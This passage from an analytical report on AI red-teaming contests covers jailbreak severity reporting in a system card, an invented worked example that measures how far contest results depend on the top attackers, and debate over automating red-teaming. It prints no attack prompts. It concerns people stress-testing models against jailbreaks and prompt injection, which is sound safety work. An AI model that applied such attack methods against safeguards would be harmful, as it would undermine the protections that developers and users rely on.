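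The reporting standard has also changed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 stated that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. On the draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, severity runs from 0 to 4 and only level 4 is critical. The statement therefore doesn't rule out level 3 jailbreaks, and it can't be compared directly with the earlier claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, so it should have the records to answer more specific questions.

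### Removing the top contributors

Organisers could use their existing logs to measure how much they depend on a few people. They would remove the top contributor's successful attacks and list the flaws that others had also found, then do the same for the top five and the top ten. They would not need to run new tests or publish names or attacks.

In an invented example, 20 people attack a model and 15 of them break it. The analyst ranks these 15 from most breaks to fewest and sorts the breaks into eight flaws.

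| Flaw | Severity | Found by | Still found without the top 1? | Without the top 5? | Without the top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Minor | 1, 2, 5, 7, 11, 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Minor | 2, 3, 8, 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Moderate | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | Moderate | 3, 5, 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | Moderate | 1, 3 | Yes | No | No |
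| G | Severe | 1 | No | No | No |
| H | Severe | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Flaws still found** | | **8 in total** | **7** | **6** | **4** |

Suppose the top five attackers made 340 of the 400 breaks, or 85%. Without them, the test would still have found six of the eight flaws, so their share of breaks greatly overstates how much coverage depended on them. But severity matters more than the number of flaws found, and without person 1, the organiser would have missed one of the two severe flaws.

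Person 15's only break exposed the other severe flaw, but removing people from the top of the ranking can never reveal that the test depended on her. The organiser should therefore also list every flaw that only one person found, whatever that person's rank. In this example, those are the two severe flaws.

Removing the top one, five or ten of the 20 participants loses one, two or four flaws, while removing the same number at random would lose an average of about 0.1, 0.6 or 1.4. Some of this difference is automatic, because people who happen to find unusual flaws also tend to rank higher. An organiser can reduce this effect by ranking people on one wave of a contest and removing the top-ranked people from the results of the next, as the two waves of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena would allow.

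The check also assumes that everyone else would have done the same work without the top people, but others might have found flaw G a week later. This matters most in a bounty that pays only the first finder. Shared tips cause the opposite error. If person 1 described flaw A in a group chat and seven others copied it, the table would show eight finders even though only one person discovered it.

An organiser who can't easily group breaks by flaw could start by grouping them by combination of model and scenario, which contest logs already record. When a test finds no breaks, as in Fable 5's private bounty, the organiser can instead subtract people's hours from the total. If leaving out the top five people cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 150, the result depends mostly on those five.

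### Automation and the next generation of experts

If so much can depend on a few people, it makes sense to let software do their routine work. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should make red-teamers more skilled, and that developers shouldn't judge it only by how many prompts it produces. A program could write variations on an expert's attack while the expert decides what to try next. Other tools could prepare recruits by showing them gradually more disturbing material.

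Much of an expert's week is probably routine. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting one attack, and some of that time may have gone on small changes that a program could have tried overnight. Its testers could then have used the time to look for a different weakness.

The objection is that people become experts by doing routine work. Beginners learn from easy breaks, and early success brings them prize money and attention. If a program finds all the easy flaws before the contest opens, newcomers will face only targets that defeat most professionals. Most newcomers to software bounties give up by their second year, even with easy bugs available.

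Fable 5's private bounty is an early sign that automated red-teaming can make bounties harder for human attackers. Anthropic had strengthened the classifiers with attacks written by its automated red-teamers, which had probably helped remove many of the easier openings before people started. The company then had to pay participants by the hour to keep them interested. Automation was only part of the difficulty, because classifier training on other data and limited access also made the task hard.

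Zhang and colleagues see content moderation, the work of reviewing harmful posts for social media companies, as a warning for red-teaming. In their account, companies automated to save money and expected the remaining moderators to work faster without more support, and many left. Elite red-teamers are in a stronger position because they are fewer and harder to replace. The paper also has no data on how many red-teamers there are, so it can't show that automation has reduced their number.

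Gray Swan's chief executive thinks fewer people can now attack the leading models, and links this to how technical it is to attack agents. Beginners can practise on older models and on open-weight ones, which will stay easy to break. But what they learn may not be enough to break the leading models, since attacks on the Arena's most vulnerable model rarely worked on its strongest.

Contest organisers could find out whether the supply of experts is shrinking by counting how many people make their first break each year and how many of those later reach the top 50. They could also reserve some new targets for beginners and keep automated attackers away from them until the contest ends. Because this would delay some fixes, it would suit test models better than products already in use. For the hardest targets, a developer could pay a beginner by the hour to work beside an expert, though this would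 take up some of the expert's time.
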